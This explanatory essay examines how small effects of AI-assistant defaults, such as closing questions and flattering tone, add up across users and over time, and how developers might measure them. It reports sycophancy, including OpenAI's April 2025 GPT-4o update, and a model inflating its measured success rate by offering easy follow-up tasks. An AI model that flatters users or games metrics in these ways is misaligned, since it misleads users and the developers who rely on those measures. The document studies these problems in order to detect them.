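*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) measured loneliness and dependence in the same trial. In the week-by-week analysis, the assigned topic and voice made no detectable difference. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were slightly lonelier and more dependent on it than their earlier scores predicted, and they socialised less. The differences were about 0.03 points for each standard deviation of extra use. Longer use may not have caused them, because participants chose how long to continue after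 the first five minutes, and a bad week could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025) found differences between the assigned groups after adjusting for time spent. People who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. People assigned personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. However, the assigned topic or voice may have changed how long people talked, which makes the adjusted comparison hard to interpret. This would be an even bigger problem in a study of closing questions, because if they affect people by making conversations longer, adjusting for length would hide the effect.

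### What an extra turn does to a decision

Suppose the assistant has just advised the person with the job offer. If it then asks "Have you checked your notice period?", it might bring up something they hadn't considered. If it asks "Would you like me to draft your acceptance?", it sets the next topic and assumes that they have decided. Asking "Is there anything else?" may only take up a few seconds.

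Researchers have tested parts of this question. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, participants felt better understood when the assistant asked about preferences they hadn't stated, but it asked before giving its recommendation rather than after it. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a paper on helping users discover what they want, includes a prompt that tells the assistant to ask specific follow-up questions and offer suggestions. Shi and colleagues found that the topic of a conversation can affect later preferences, but they assigned the topics, so we don't know how often a closing question would change the topic. The evidence that longer use does harm is only correlational.

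None of these studies compared the decisions people made after replies with and without a closing question. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same advice about a job offer and changing only the last line. One group's reply would end with no offer of help, another's with an offer to draft an acceptance, and a third's with an offer to draft either an acceptance or a refusal. If only the offer to draft an acceptance led more people to take the job, then what the assistant offered to draft would matter more than the extra turn in the conversation.

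Such an experiment should also check how carefully people read the draft, because answering a closing question might make them feel that the assistant understands what they want. If so, they could miss a wrong start date in the acceptance, much as Zheng and colleagues' participants missed the late delivery of the lock.

### Longer sessions or useful next steps

Closing questions could make money for a service that shows advertisements, because longer sessions give it more chances to show them. The Netflix study cites an argument that platforms actually use autoplay for advertising revenue rather than convenience. That argument is about motives, however, and the study didn't measure revenue.

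The commercial explanation fits ChatGPT's free users best, since OpenAI sells advertising. A subscriber pays the same fee however long they talk, and each extra reply costs OpenAI money. But a subscriber who uses ChatGPT more may be less likely to cancel.

Assistants may also offer a next step because users often want one. About half of the people who had turned off Netflix's autoplay planned to turn it back on, often because it was convenient, while about a third planned to leave it off. Some of those who planned to turn it back on just wanted things as they had been, which is better evidence of inertia than of usefulness. Students in one course answered 46% of the closing questions, so they presumably found some of them worth answering.

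OpenAI's decision to reduce teasers fits its stated commitment not to aim for time spent, but teasers that annoy people could also be bad for business, so the decision doesn't settle the matter. Whatever the motive, the wording of an offer affects how useful it is. When an assistant says "I can tell you these three things", it holds back information it could have included, and the user has to send another message to get it. Many users won't want an email drafted, so an assistant that offers to draft one isn't holding anything back.

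A developer could stop the assistant from offering drafts to some users and count how many ask for one anyway. If most do, the offer mainly saves typing. If few do, the offer may be revealing a need that users hadn't thought to mention, or it may be producing drafts they don't need. Users might say "yes" in either case, so the developer would also have to find out how many of the drafts they use.

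## When do small shifts add up, and when do they cancel?

Most effects researchers have measured are small for any one user. People often argue that these effects "compound" because so many people use assistants, but that can mean three different things, any of which can happen without the others. An effect adds up across people when many users get the same default. It builds up in one person when each use moves them a little further. It spreads when users pass it on to people who never saw the assistant's reply.

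### Adding across people

The arithmetic of adding is short:

changed decisions = *N* × *q* × *Δ*

Here *N* is the number of users who get the default, *q* is the share of them who face the decision, and *Δ* is the change in the chance that they choose a particular option. If a billion users get the default, 10% of them face the decision, and the chance shifts by 0.1 percentage points, 100,000 decisions change.

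That total is only as accurate as the estimate of *Δ*. If the 0.1 points came from a small published experiment, a developer might divide it by six, because the average effect nudge units found was roughly a sixth of the average reported in journals. People's later behaviour may also undo part of the effect. With automatic enrolment, the estimated gain in saving shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6 in the long run. The table applies both reductions in turn.

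| Estimate | Shift (percentage points) | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Cut to a sixth | 0.017 | 16,700 |
| After offsets as large as in retirement saving | 0.0045 | 4,500 |

Neither reduction comes from research on assistants, so neither 4,500 nor 100,000 is a forecast. But 100,000 is about 22 times as large as 4,500, even though both figures assume the same number of users. Whether 4,500 is a lot depends on the decision. It would be serious if these people failed to call an ambulance, but it would matter little if they picked a different film.

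The formula also gives a net figure. A shift of 0.1 percentage points could mean that 0.1% of people changed their minds, all in the same direction, or that 5.1% changed their minds one way and 5% the other. In the second case, the default altered about ten million decisions, and 100,000 is the difference between the two groups.

A warm or sycophantic tone could easily have effects that cancel across a population, because it encourages whatever each user already leans towards. It might persuade some people to take a job and others to turn one down, while the number of people in work hardly changes. But those who accepted a bad job or turned down a good one would still be worse off.

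A tiny average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) includes an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman, in which a programme that raises students' grades by an average of 0.1 on a four-point scale might raise them by a full point for one student in ten and do nothing for the others. Yes-or-no decisions always follow this pattern, since a default that changes one decision in 1,000 reverses that decision completely and has no effect on the other 999.

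### Votes from a Facebook message

Facebook has run one of the few experiments large enough to measure a total instead of projecting it from a small sample. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, it showed a message encouraging people to vote to nearly all adult American users who logged in. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that about 60 million users saw a version with the faces of friends who had said they had voted, about 611,000 saw the message without faces, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers looked up 6.3 million of these users in public voting records.

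The version with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. Multiplying that by 60 million users gives about 234,000 votes, but Bond and colleagues reported about 60,000. The follow-up paper, *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017), explains the method. The researchers counted only users whom they could match to a voting record, then scaled up because the records covered about 40% of registered voters:

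6.3 million × 0.0039 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 61,000

The figure of 60,000 votes is cautious because it assumes that the message had no effect on anyone the researchers couldn't match. Even with 61 million people in the experiment, the estimate of 0.39 points has a standard error of 0.17, so chance alone would allow anything from about 9,000 to 114,000 votes.

Bond and colleagues detected no effect on turnout from the message without faces, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way. That message had the same text, button and link to polling places as the one with faces. If its effect really was zero, showing it to 60 million people would have produced no extra votes.

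Bond and colleagues also estimated that the message led another 280,000 people to vote because a close friend had seen it. This seems surprisingly large next to the 60,000 direct votes, but it is possible if people who would have voted anyway mentioned the message to their friends. However, Bond and colleagues chose the cut-off for a "close friend" arbitrarily. Jones and colleagues used a stricter cut-off when they repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, and their ratio was smaller, with about 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 through friends. They estimated a direct effect of 0.24 percentage points after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. Without that adjustment, the estimate was 0.17 points and indistinguishable from zero.

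Together, the two experiments are decent evidence that a very small effect can be real and can produce tens of thousands of extra votes. It is less clear whether those votes change who wins. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, but a neutral message brings out voters on both sides, so most of the extra votes cancel out.

### More people at the extremes

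Some harms happen only to people far from the average. Suppose the time people put off seeing a doctor follows a bell curve, and anyone more than two standard deviations above the average waits long enough to come to harm. That is 2.28% of people. If an assistant's default makes everyone slightly more willing to wait, shifting the whole curve up by 0.05 standard deviations, the share rises to 2.56%, which is 2.8 million more people for every billion.

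A shortcut gives nearly the same answer:

extra share ≈ *δ* × height of the curve at the threshold

where *δ* is the shift in standard deviations. Because the curve is highest in the middle, most of the people who cross any line cross it there. The same shift would move about 20 million people per billion past the old average, and only about 240,000 past three standard deviations. In proportion, though, the extremes grow fastest. The group beyond two standard deviations grows by 12%, and the group beyond three by 18%.

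In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) made a similar argument about disease, separating the question of why one person falls ill from the question of why a population has so many cases. Prevention can focus on protecting the most susceptible people, which is the "high-risk" approach, or on reducing the cause for everyone, which is the population approach. The population approach can prevent more cases even though each person gains very little, because so many people are at slightly raised risk. Rose also warned that when everyone in a population has the same exposure, comparing sick people with healthy ones shows only who is susceptible and can't reveal the exposure as a cause. An assistant default that reaches every user is an exposure of this kind.

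Critics reply that the population approach works only if risk rises steadily across the whole range. If people near the average face no extra risk, moving them achieves nothing. They also argue that doctors have become better at finding people at high risk, and that it is hard to justify asking millions of people to put up with something that will never benefit them.

The case for targeting is stronger for assistants than for most public health campaigns, because users often describe the risk in the conversation. An assistant can urge someone with chest pain to call an ambulance without making everyone else more anxious about their health. But people who leave out the important symptom, as many did in Bean and colleagues' experiment, get only the general default.

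The calculation of 2.8 million also assumes that the default moves everyone by the same amount, which leaves the spread unchanged. But Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot drew people with opposite leanings closer together. If a default shifted the average by 0.05 standard deviations but also narrowed the spread by 2%, the number of people beyond the threshold would rise by about 560,000 per billion, a fifth of the original figure. If the spread narrowed slightly more, fewer people would be at the extreme than before. A developer who measured only the average could not tell whether that number had risen or fallen.

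### One adviser or many

Human advisers make mistakes too, and some of them cancel. One financial adviser tells clients to put too much of their savings into shares, another tells them to put in too little, and the total that everyone invests comes out about right. How much cancels depends on how alike the errors are:

variance of the average error = *σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*]

Here *n* is the number of advisers and *σ* is the typical size of one adviser's error. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if two advisers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't change.

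Suppose a million people each ask a different adviser how much to put into shares, and each adviser is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. The table shows how far off the average answer would typically be.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error in the average answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 points |
| 0.01 | 1 point |
| 0.1 | 3.2 points |
| 1 | 10 points |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors makes the average error 100 times larger than if the errors were unrelated. Human advisers' errors are correlated to some extent, because advisers read the same textbooks and may earn commission on the same products. The correlation is much closer to 1 for copies of one model answering the same question, though their replies vary a little with chance and the user's wording.

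The correlation changes how much the total number of people who get bad advice can vary, but not the average. Independent advisers produce about the same number of mistakes every year, while a single model might make almost none on a given question, or make the same one a million times. It makes no difference to a client whether other people's advisers made the opposite mistake. The total matters most when people's decisions affect each other, for example if they all buy the same shares or turn up at the same clinic. But a developer that notices the mistake can correct every copy of the model at once, which nobody can do with a million human advisers.

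Users differ, and a model could give them different advice. Pourdavood (2026) tested this in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, using Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model. The study turned 55 questions from an international values survey into requests for advice, such as one from a parent whose son had just come out as gay. Pourdavood sent each request once with no mention of a country and again with a sentence saying the user was writing from one of 12 countries. A second copy of the model then rated the position each reply implied, and a human who checked 40 of the ratings mostly agreed with them.

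Naming the country hardly changed Claude's positions. The average shift, ignoring direction, was d = 0.108, and no country's overall shift was statistically significant. In 75% of the comparisons with countries that had survey data, the rating didn't change. When it did, it moved towards the country's average 60% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, gave almost identical answers to the original survey questions, with an average difference of 0.41 points on scales that mostly ran to 10 or less.

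These are positions on values, and a consistent position isn't necessarily an error. Few people would want advice about beating children to depend on where the parent lives. One sentence naming a country is also a weak clue to what a particular user believes, since people within a country disagree. But if Claude's advice on some question is wrong, these results suggest it will be wrong in much the same way for users in Sweden and Bangladesh. Switching to another company's product may not help much, because all 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned towards the user's side.

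### Repetition in one person

Psychologists disagree about how much a small effect matters when it is repeated. Funder and Ozer think their colleagues dismiss small effects too quickly, and they give an example from baseball. A batter's skill has a correlation of only about 0.056 with success in any single turn at bat. But a typical player bats about 550 times in a season, and over that many turns skill helps separate the best teams from the worst. They apply the same reasoning to a highly agreeable student, assuming that her agreeableness makes any single conversation only slightly more likely to go well. If she has 20 conversations a day, she reaches 550 in less than a month.

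Funder and Ozer make a similar argument about numbers of people. In their example, a political consultant has to choose between two advertisements that 30 million people will see, and experiments show a difference between them of *r* = 0.05 (a *d* of about 0.1 for two groups of equal size). They call the choice obviously consequential. With a difference that large it would be, but real effects may be far smaller. The Facebook message's direct effect was roughly 0.004 on the same scale.

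In 2022, Götz and colleagues called small effects the "indispensable foundation" of a cumulative psychology, partly because they become meaningful over time and at scale. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, replied that nobody should assume small effects accumulate without evidence. Götz and colleagues had cited the Implicit Association Test, a measure of unconscious bias, but Primbs and colleagues said its researchers had not shown that its small effects accumulate. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues examined 48 articles that cited Götz and colleagues' paper. Of these, 31 cited it to defend the importance of some effect, and none considered any counterargument.

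One disputed example is aspirin, whose correlation with avoiding a heart attack is only 0.03. Funder and Ozer cite a calculation that this meant 85 fewer attacks among 10,845 people. In response, Primbs and colleagues compare aspirin to a bulletproof vest. Giving everyone a vest would barely change the average person's chance of dying, because hardly anyone gets shot, but it would greatly help those who do. Aspirin likewise has a substantial effect on the few people who would otherwise have had an attack. Most psychology experiments don't include a large majority who could never have benefited, so a small average effect there may simply be a small effect.

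A small average effect is better evidence of something important for emergency department referrals than for tone. A referral is irrelevant to most users but could save a few lives, so a small average may hide a large benefit to those few. Nearly every user who asks for advice encounters the assistant's tone, so a small average is more likely to mean that tone has little effect on each of them.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Funder and Ozer accept that repeated effects can level off, reverse or disappear, and they ask for theories that predict when. Anvari and colleagues accept that effects can accumulate, but they point out that people may get used to something (habituation), push back against it, or return to their usual level after a while. They mainly disagree about whether someone who says that a small effect matters has to show that it builds up.

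A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a week of using an assistant moves some attitude by 0.01 standard deviations. If every week adds the same amount and nothing fades, the total after a year is 0.52, which is a substantial change. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each week, the total levels off at

0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.10

The shift also levels off at 0.10 if nothing fades but each week has only 90% of the effect of the week before, which is one way to describe habituation. The two cases look the same while people keep using the assistant. If they stop, a shift that fades will disappear, but one that levelled off through habituation will remain.

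Studies of assistants don't yet show which of these is closest. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the share of people willing to confide in an AI rose by about 12 percentage points over a month of daily personal conversations, while a single five-minute conversation made a difference of about 25. The questions and comparison groups differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that each day adds as much as the first. Older research on conformity found a similar limit. Anvari and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment in which Stanley Milgram had groups of up to 15 people stare at an empty sky. More passers-by looked up as the group grew, but beyond five people, extra starers made little difference.

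### How chatbots' favourite words spread

Nobody has a comparable record of decisions across whole populations. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers mostly evaluate models and study their effects on society much less. Word use is an exception because people leave so many records of how they write and talk.

ChatGPT's early models used "delve" far more than people did. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since extended to April 2026) examined use of the word in 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation. The researchers estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts,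 the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. It was about 30% higher in education and business podcasts. In sports podcasts, the word became slightly less common.

The pattern extended beyond one word. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common after the release and eight became less common, though only 13 of the rises and two of the falls were clear. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis using false release dates from before ChatGPT existed, they found no such rise.

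They also ran an experiment to see whether talking to a chatbot could cause this. 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The players then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. But the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts longer than a few minutes, and nobody has a reason to resist saying "mug". People may be harder to influence on subjects they have views about, such as a family quarrel.

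Use of "delve" fell after mid-2024. By the last six months of the data, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample covering all topics. Journalists and social media users were by then treating the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid it. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common, perhaps because fewer people had noticed them.

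Changes in written language are larger, but they are weaker evidence of influence on people, because an assistant may have written the text. In abstracts from one large scientific publisher, the share containing "underscore" rose from 0.1% in 2021 to 2.5% in 2025, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026). Yet in the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, "underscore" was one of the few favoured words that clearly became less common. Scientists seem to accept the word in a draft without starting to use it in conversation. Changes in news writing are smaller and more mixed. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words typical of AI became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, with an average rise of 15%. Use of similar words that AI doesn't favour fell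 by 4.5%.

Changes in vocabulary don't necessarily lead to changes in anything else. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They found 796 words that surged after 2022, 199 that declined, including "good" and "happen", and 71 that rose and then dropped, as "delve" did. They call this a negligible part of a vocabulary of tens of millions of words, which is a little unfair because they tested only 14,484 common words, and about 7% of those changed. Their conclusion is better supported by their other results, which show that the variety of words within papers, the range of topics in most fields and the way computer scientists organise their papers mostly continued their pre-ChatGPT trends.

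Yakura and colleagues worry about a loop in which people pick up a model's habits and later models learn those habits from people. They also simulated a network in which one speaker never changes their word. When that speaker was connected to very many others, as an assistant is, the word spread much further than when the speaker was an ordinary member, and it reached people who had no direct contact with the speaker. The simulation shows that an assistant could spread a word this way, but the result depends on the central speaker never changing. That assumption does not always hold for assistants, since OpenAI did change its models' vocabulary.

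Feedback can be added to the arithmetic of totals. If each changed decision leads to *m* others, and those lead to more at the same rate, then

total change = direct change ÷ (1 − *m*)

as long as *m* is below 1. With *m* at 0.2, the 100,000 decisions become 125,000. When speakers started to avoid "delve", *m* had in effect turned negative. Friends produced at least two extra votes for every direct one in the Facebook experiments, but voting happens on one day, so the chain had little time to continue, and the message showed people which of their friends had voted. An assistant's advice about a job offer reaches one person in private, and unless they talk about it, *m* is zero.

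## Could a developer detect an effect this small?

All of these totals depend on *Δ*, the shift in the chance that a user makes a particular decision. A developer can estimate *Δ* with an A/B test of a new default against the old one. The smaller the shift, the more people the test needs.

### How many people a test needs

For a yes-or-no decision, the usual rule is

people in each group ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *δ*²

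where *p* is the share of people who would decide that way under the old default and *δ* is the smallest shift the developer wants to detect. A test of this size has 80% power, which means that if the true shift is *δ*, the result will be statistically significant four times out of five.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) explain where the 16 comes from in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). The difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors larger than this threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting *δ* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives 15.7*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *δ*², and they round the 15.7 up to 16.

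Suppose that 10% of people would choose some option under the old default, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09.

| Shift to detect (percentage points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14,400 |
| 0.1 | 1.44 million |
| 0.017 | about 50 million |
| 0.0045 | about 711 million |

Detecting a shift one-tenth the size takes 100 times as many people. The last two rows show what remained of a 0.1-point shift after it was reduced for exaggerated results and later offsets. Two groups of 711 million would include more people than use ChatGPT in a week. An experiment on ChatGPT's users therefore couldn't reliably detect a default that changed 4,500 decisions among 100 million people.

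A large developer could detect a shift of 0.1 points. The table counts only users who face the decision during the test, so if only a tenth of users do, each group needs 14.4 million users. The two groups together would be only 2.4% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Academics can rarely run tests this large, and most of their experiments on assistants have had between a hundred and a few thousand participants.

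Small experiments can also mislead. If the true shift is 0.1 points and each group has 1,000 people, a result has to reach about 2.6 points to be significant, which is 26 times the true shift. About four in ten of the significant results would point in the wrong direction. Kohavi and colleagues cite a website that publishes A/B tests, which reported that a new page had raised the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337%, based on 82 visitors to the old page and 75 to the new one. Detecting a 10% rise would have taken 41,642 visitors per page.

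Large companies have a different problem in that most of the ideas they test don't work. At Booking.com and Netflix, about one in ten succeeds. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that at this success rate, 22% of statistically significant improvements are false alarms, even in tests with 80% power.

Conversations may further increase the number of users needed. An odd reply can change what the user writes next, which changes the next reply. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows in a simplified model how this makes averages over a whole conversation noisier. If half of each disturbance carries over to the next turn, a test based on long conversations needs about four times as many users.

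### What an A/B test records

Someone who asks an assistant about a job offer may accept the offer two days later, in an email to the employer. The developer sees the conversation but not the acceptance, so its A/B tests usually measure something other than the user's decision.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes 27 experiments on an assistant already in use, which measured users' engagement over seven days. To predict the results, the team trained a classifier on whether people came back within six hours of a session. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) also judges chatbot tests mainly by engagement, measuring how many people engage and how much. These are reasonable measures of whether people use a product. But when tailored arguments changed how people ranked companies as investments, their ratings of the chatbot stayed the same, and return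 visits could easily miss such a change too.

A better assistant can even score lower in an A/B test. In an example from Li, 100 people ask each of two models to draft a routine email, and both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time. The second model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it a harder task next, such as raising a concern about their team's direction. It succeeds on 70% of hard tasks, compared with 30% for the first model. But because it gets so many hard tasks, its overall success rate is about 81%, compared with 87% for the first model.

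The reverse can happen too. Li points out that a model can raise its success rate by ending responses with offers of easy follow-up tasks, such as "If you want, I can also...". A developer that looked only at the overall rate might conclude that these offers had improved the assistant.

An A/B test is also less reliable when one user's version affects other people. If a user with the new default passes its advice on to a friend who has the old one, the two groups become more alike and the test underestimates the effect. In the Facebook voting experiments, the estimated effect through friends was larger than the direct one. A developer could randomise whole towns instead of individuals, which would keep most friends in the same group. But there are far fewer towns than users, so the estimate would be less precise.

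The short length of most tests is a further problem. Most A/B tests last two weeks or less, according to a survey of 13 organisations cited in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that short tests usually show the correct direction of an effect. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

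The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with weaker filters against clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. People may similarly enjoy flattery at first and later stop trusting the assistant. Sigerson and colleagues say only that chatbots may pose a similar problem. Their examples also concern how much people use a product, so the 95% figure doesn't show that two weeks is long enough to measure effects on decisions.

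### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of A/B tests missing a bad default is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April and later withdrew it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what happened.

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal, a score used in training to make some replies more likely than others, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial individually,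 so testing them one at a time would not have been enough to detect the problem.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how they used ChatGPT.

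In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that the company called this version HH internally. Four employees told them that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. In the newspaper's slightly different account, a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH "off", and the article describes the model as too eager to continue conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. In both accounts, OpenAI's managers chose the test results over the testers' doubts.

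Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring an earlier version of the model.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG. The company described GG's behaviour as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The default therefore stayed somewhat sycophantic until August, when GPT-5, a less validating model, replaced it.

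A larger A/B test would not have prevented this. It would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the replies, which may well have been true. The complaints show that the change was obvious, but not that most users disliked it, because the people who complained were not a random sample. A default that was only slightly more flattering might have done as well in the A/B test without provoking any complaints.

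OpenAI changed its launch review afterwards. It committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, announce subtle updates as well as large ones and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its release.

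These changes address the April failure fairly well. They would be less useful against a shift of 0.1 points in some decision, which testers are unlikely to notice and a sycophancy test may not measure.

### Longer tests and follow-up surveys

To see slower effects, a developer can keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old default for months after everyone else has changed. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. A holdout can show whether an effect on usage or ratings persists, grows, fades or reverses once the novelty has worn off.

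Holdouts are hard to run well because companies keep changing their products, so after six months the two groups may differ in dozens of ways. A developer can reduce this problem by giving both groups the same model and varying only one sentence in the system prompt, such as an instruction about closing questions. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that people learn nothing from most long holdouts and recommends them only when there is a clear question to answer.

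A holdout still records only what the developer can see. To learn what people decided, the developer has to ask them or find another record, as the Facebook researchers did when they looked up users in voting files. Suppose a company surveys users a month after those users asked about a job offer, and 5% reply. To detect a one-point difference from a baseline of 10%, the company would have to invite 288,000 people in each group, which is feasible, but a difference of 0.1 points would require 28.8 million in each.

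Collecting more replies won't fix a biased survey. Out of politeness, people may say they followed a chatbot's advice when they didn't, as some may have done in the British trial of GPT-4o. If politeness inflates the answers equally in both groups, comparing the groups removes much of the bias. But a warmer assistant may make people more polite about it or more willing to answer, and then the survey would show a difference even if nobody's decision had changed.

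*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends specifying what would count as a harmful change and keeping different kinds of evidence separate. For example, if users ask for more advice, their use has changed, but they may be no worse off. Defining harmful change in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

### Analysing conversations in bulk

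Developers can also search conversations for signs of harm without having employees read them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 this way. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that someone comes to believe something false, makes value judgements that aren't really their own or acts against their own values.

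A small model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for the potential to cause each kind of harm. If it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user writing that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. Finally, the system grouped similar cases and summarised them without revealing individual conversations.

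| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

An average across all users would hide cases this rare. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

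The rates are approximate. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level, but an error of one level can turn "moderate" into "severe". The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Signs of actual harm were recorded only if users mentioned it in the same conversation, so someone who regretted a message the next day and never told Claude would not appear in the table.

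The study doesn't show that any default caused these cases, because it only observed ordinary use. A developer could find out whether one does by applying the same method to conversations from an A/B test. To detect a 10% rise in the 0.076% rate, it would need about 2.1 million conversations with each version, and somewhat more if many came from the same people. That number is practical for a large company, and the test would measure something closer to harm than return visits.

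Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many of them had expressed regret, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Training on these ratings could therefore reward replies that misled people most successfully, which is close to what OpenAI thinks went wrong with GPT-4o.

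### Comparing an assistant's influence with deliberation

Measuring a shift in opinion, even perfectly, doesn't show whether the shift is good or bad. If an assistant makes people more favourable to nuclear power, it may have misled them or told them something they didn't know. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose judging such shifts by comparing them with how opinions change when people deliberate together.

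Their standard comes from deliberative polls. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey with the same people.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects including taxes, energy and how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss the proposals and the rest to discuss travel. Among people who discussed the proposals, average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the original polls. There was no such pattern among those who discussed travel.

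Deliberation in the polls had brought people's opinions closer together, but opinions became slightly more spread out after conversations with the models. The increase was not clearly different from the one in the travel group, so the models may not have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain why the models didn't bring opinions closer together, but they didn't test this. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot did bring people closer together, though mostly on decisions unrelated to politics.

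The six models had similar effects on opinions, although users rated them quite differently, which is another sign that ratings are a poor guide to influence. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed sizeable differences between models and had no chance of detecting a small change in one model's tone.

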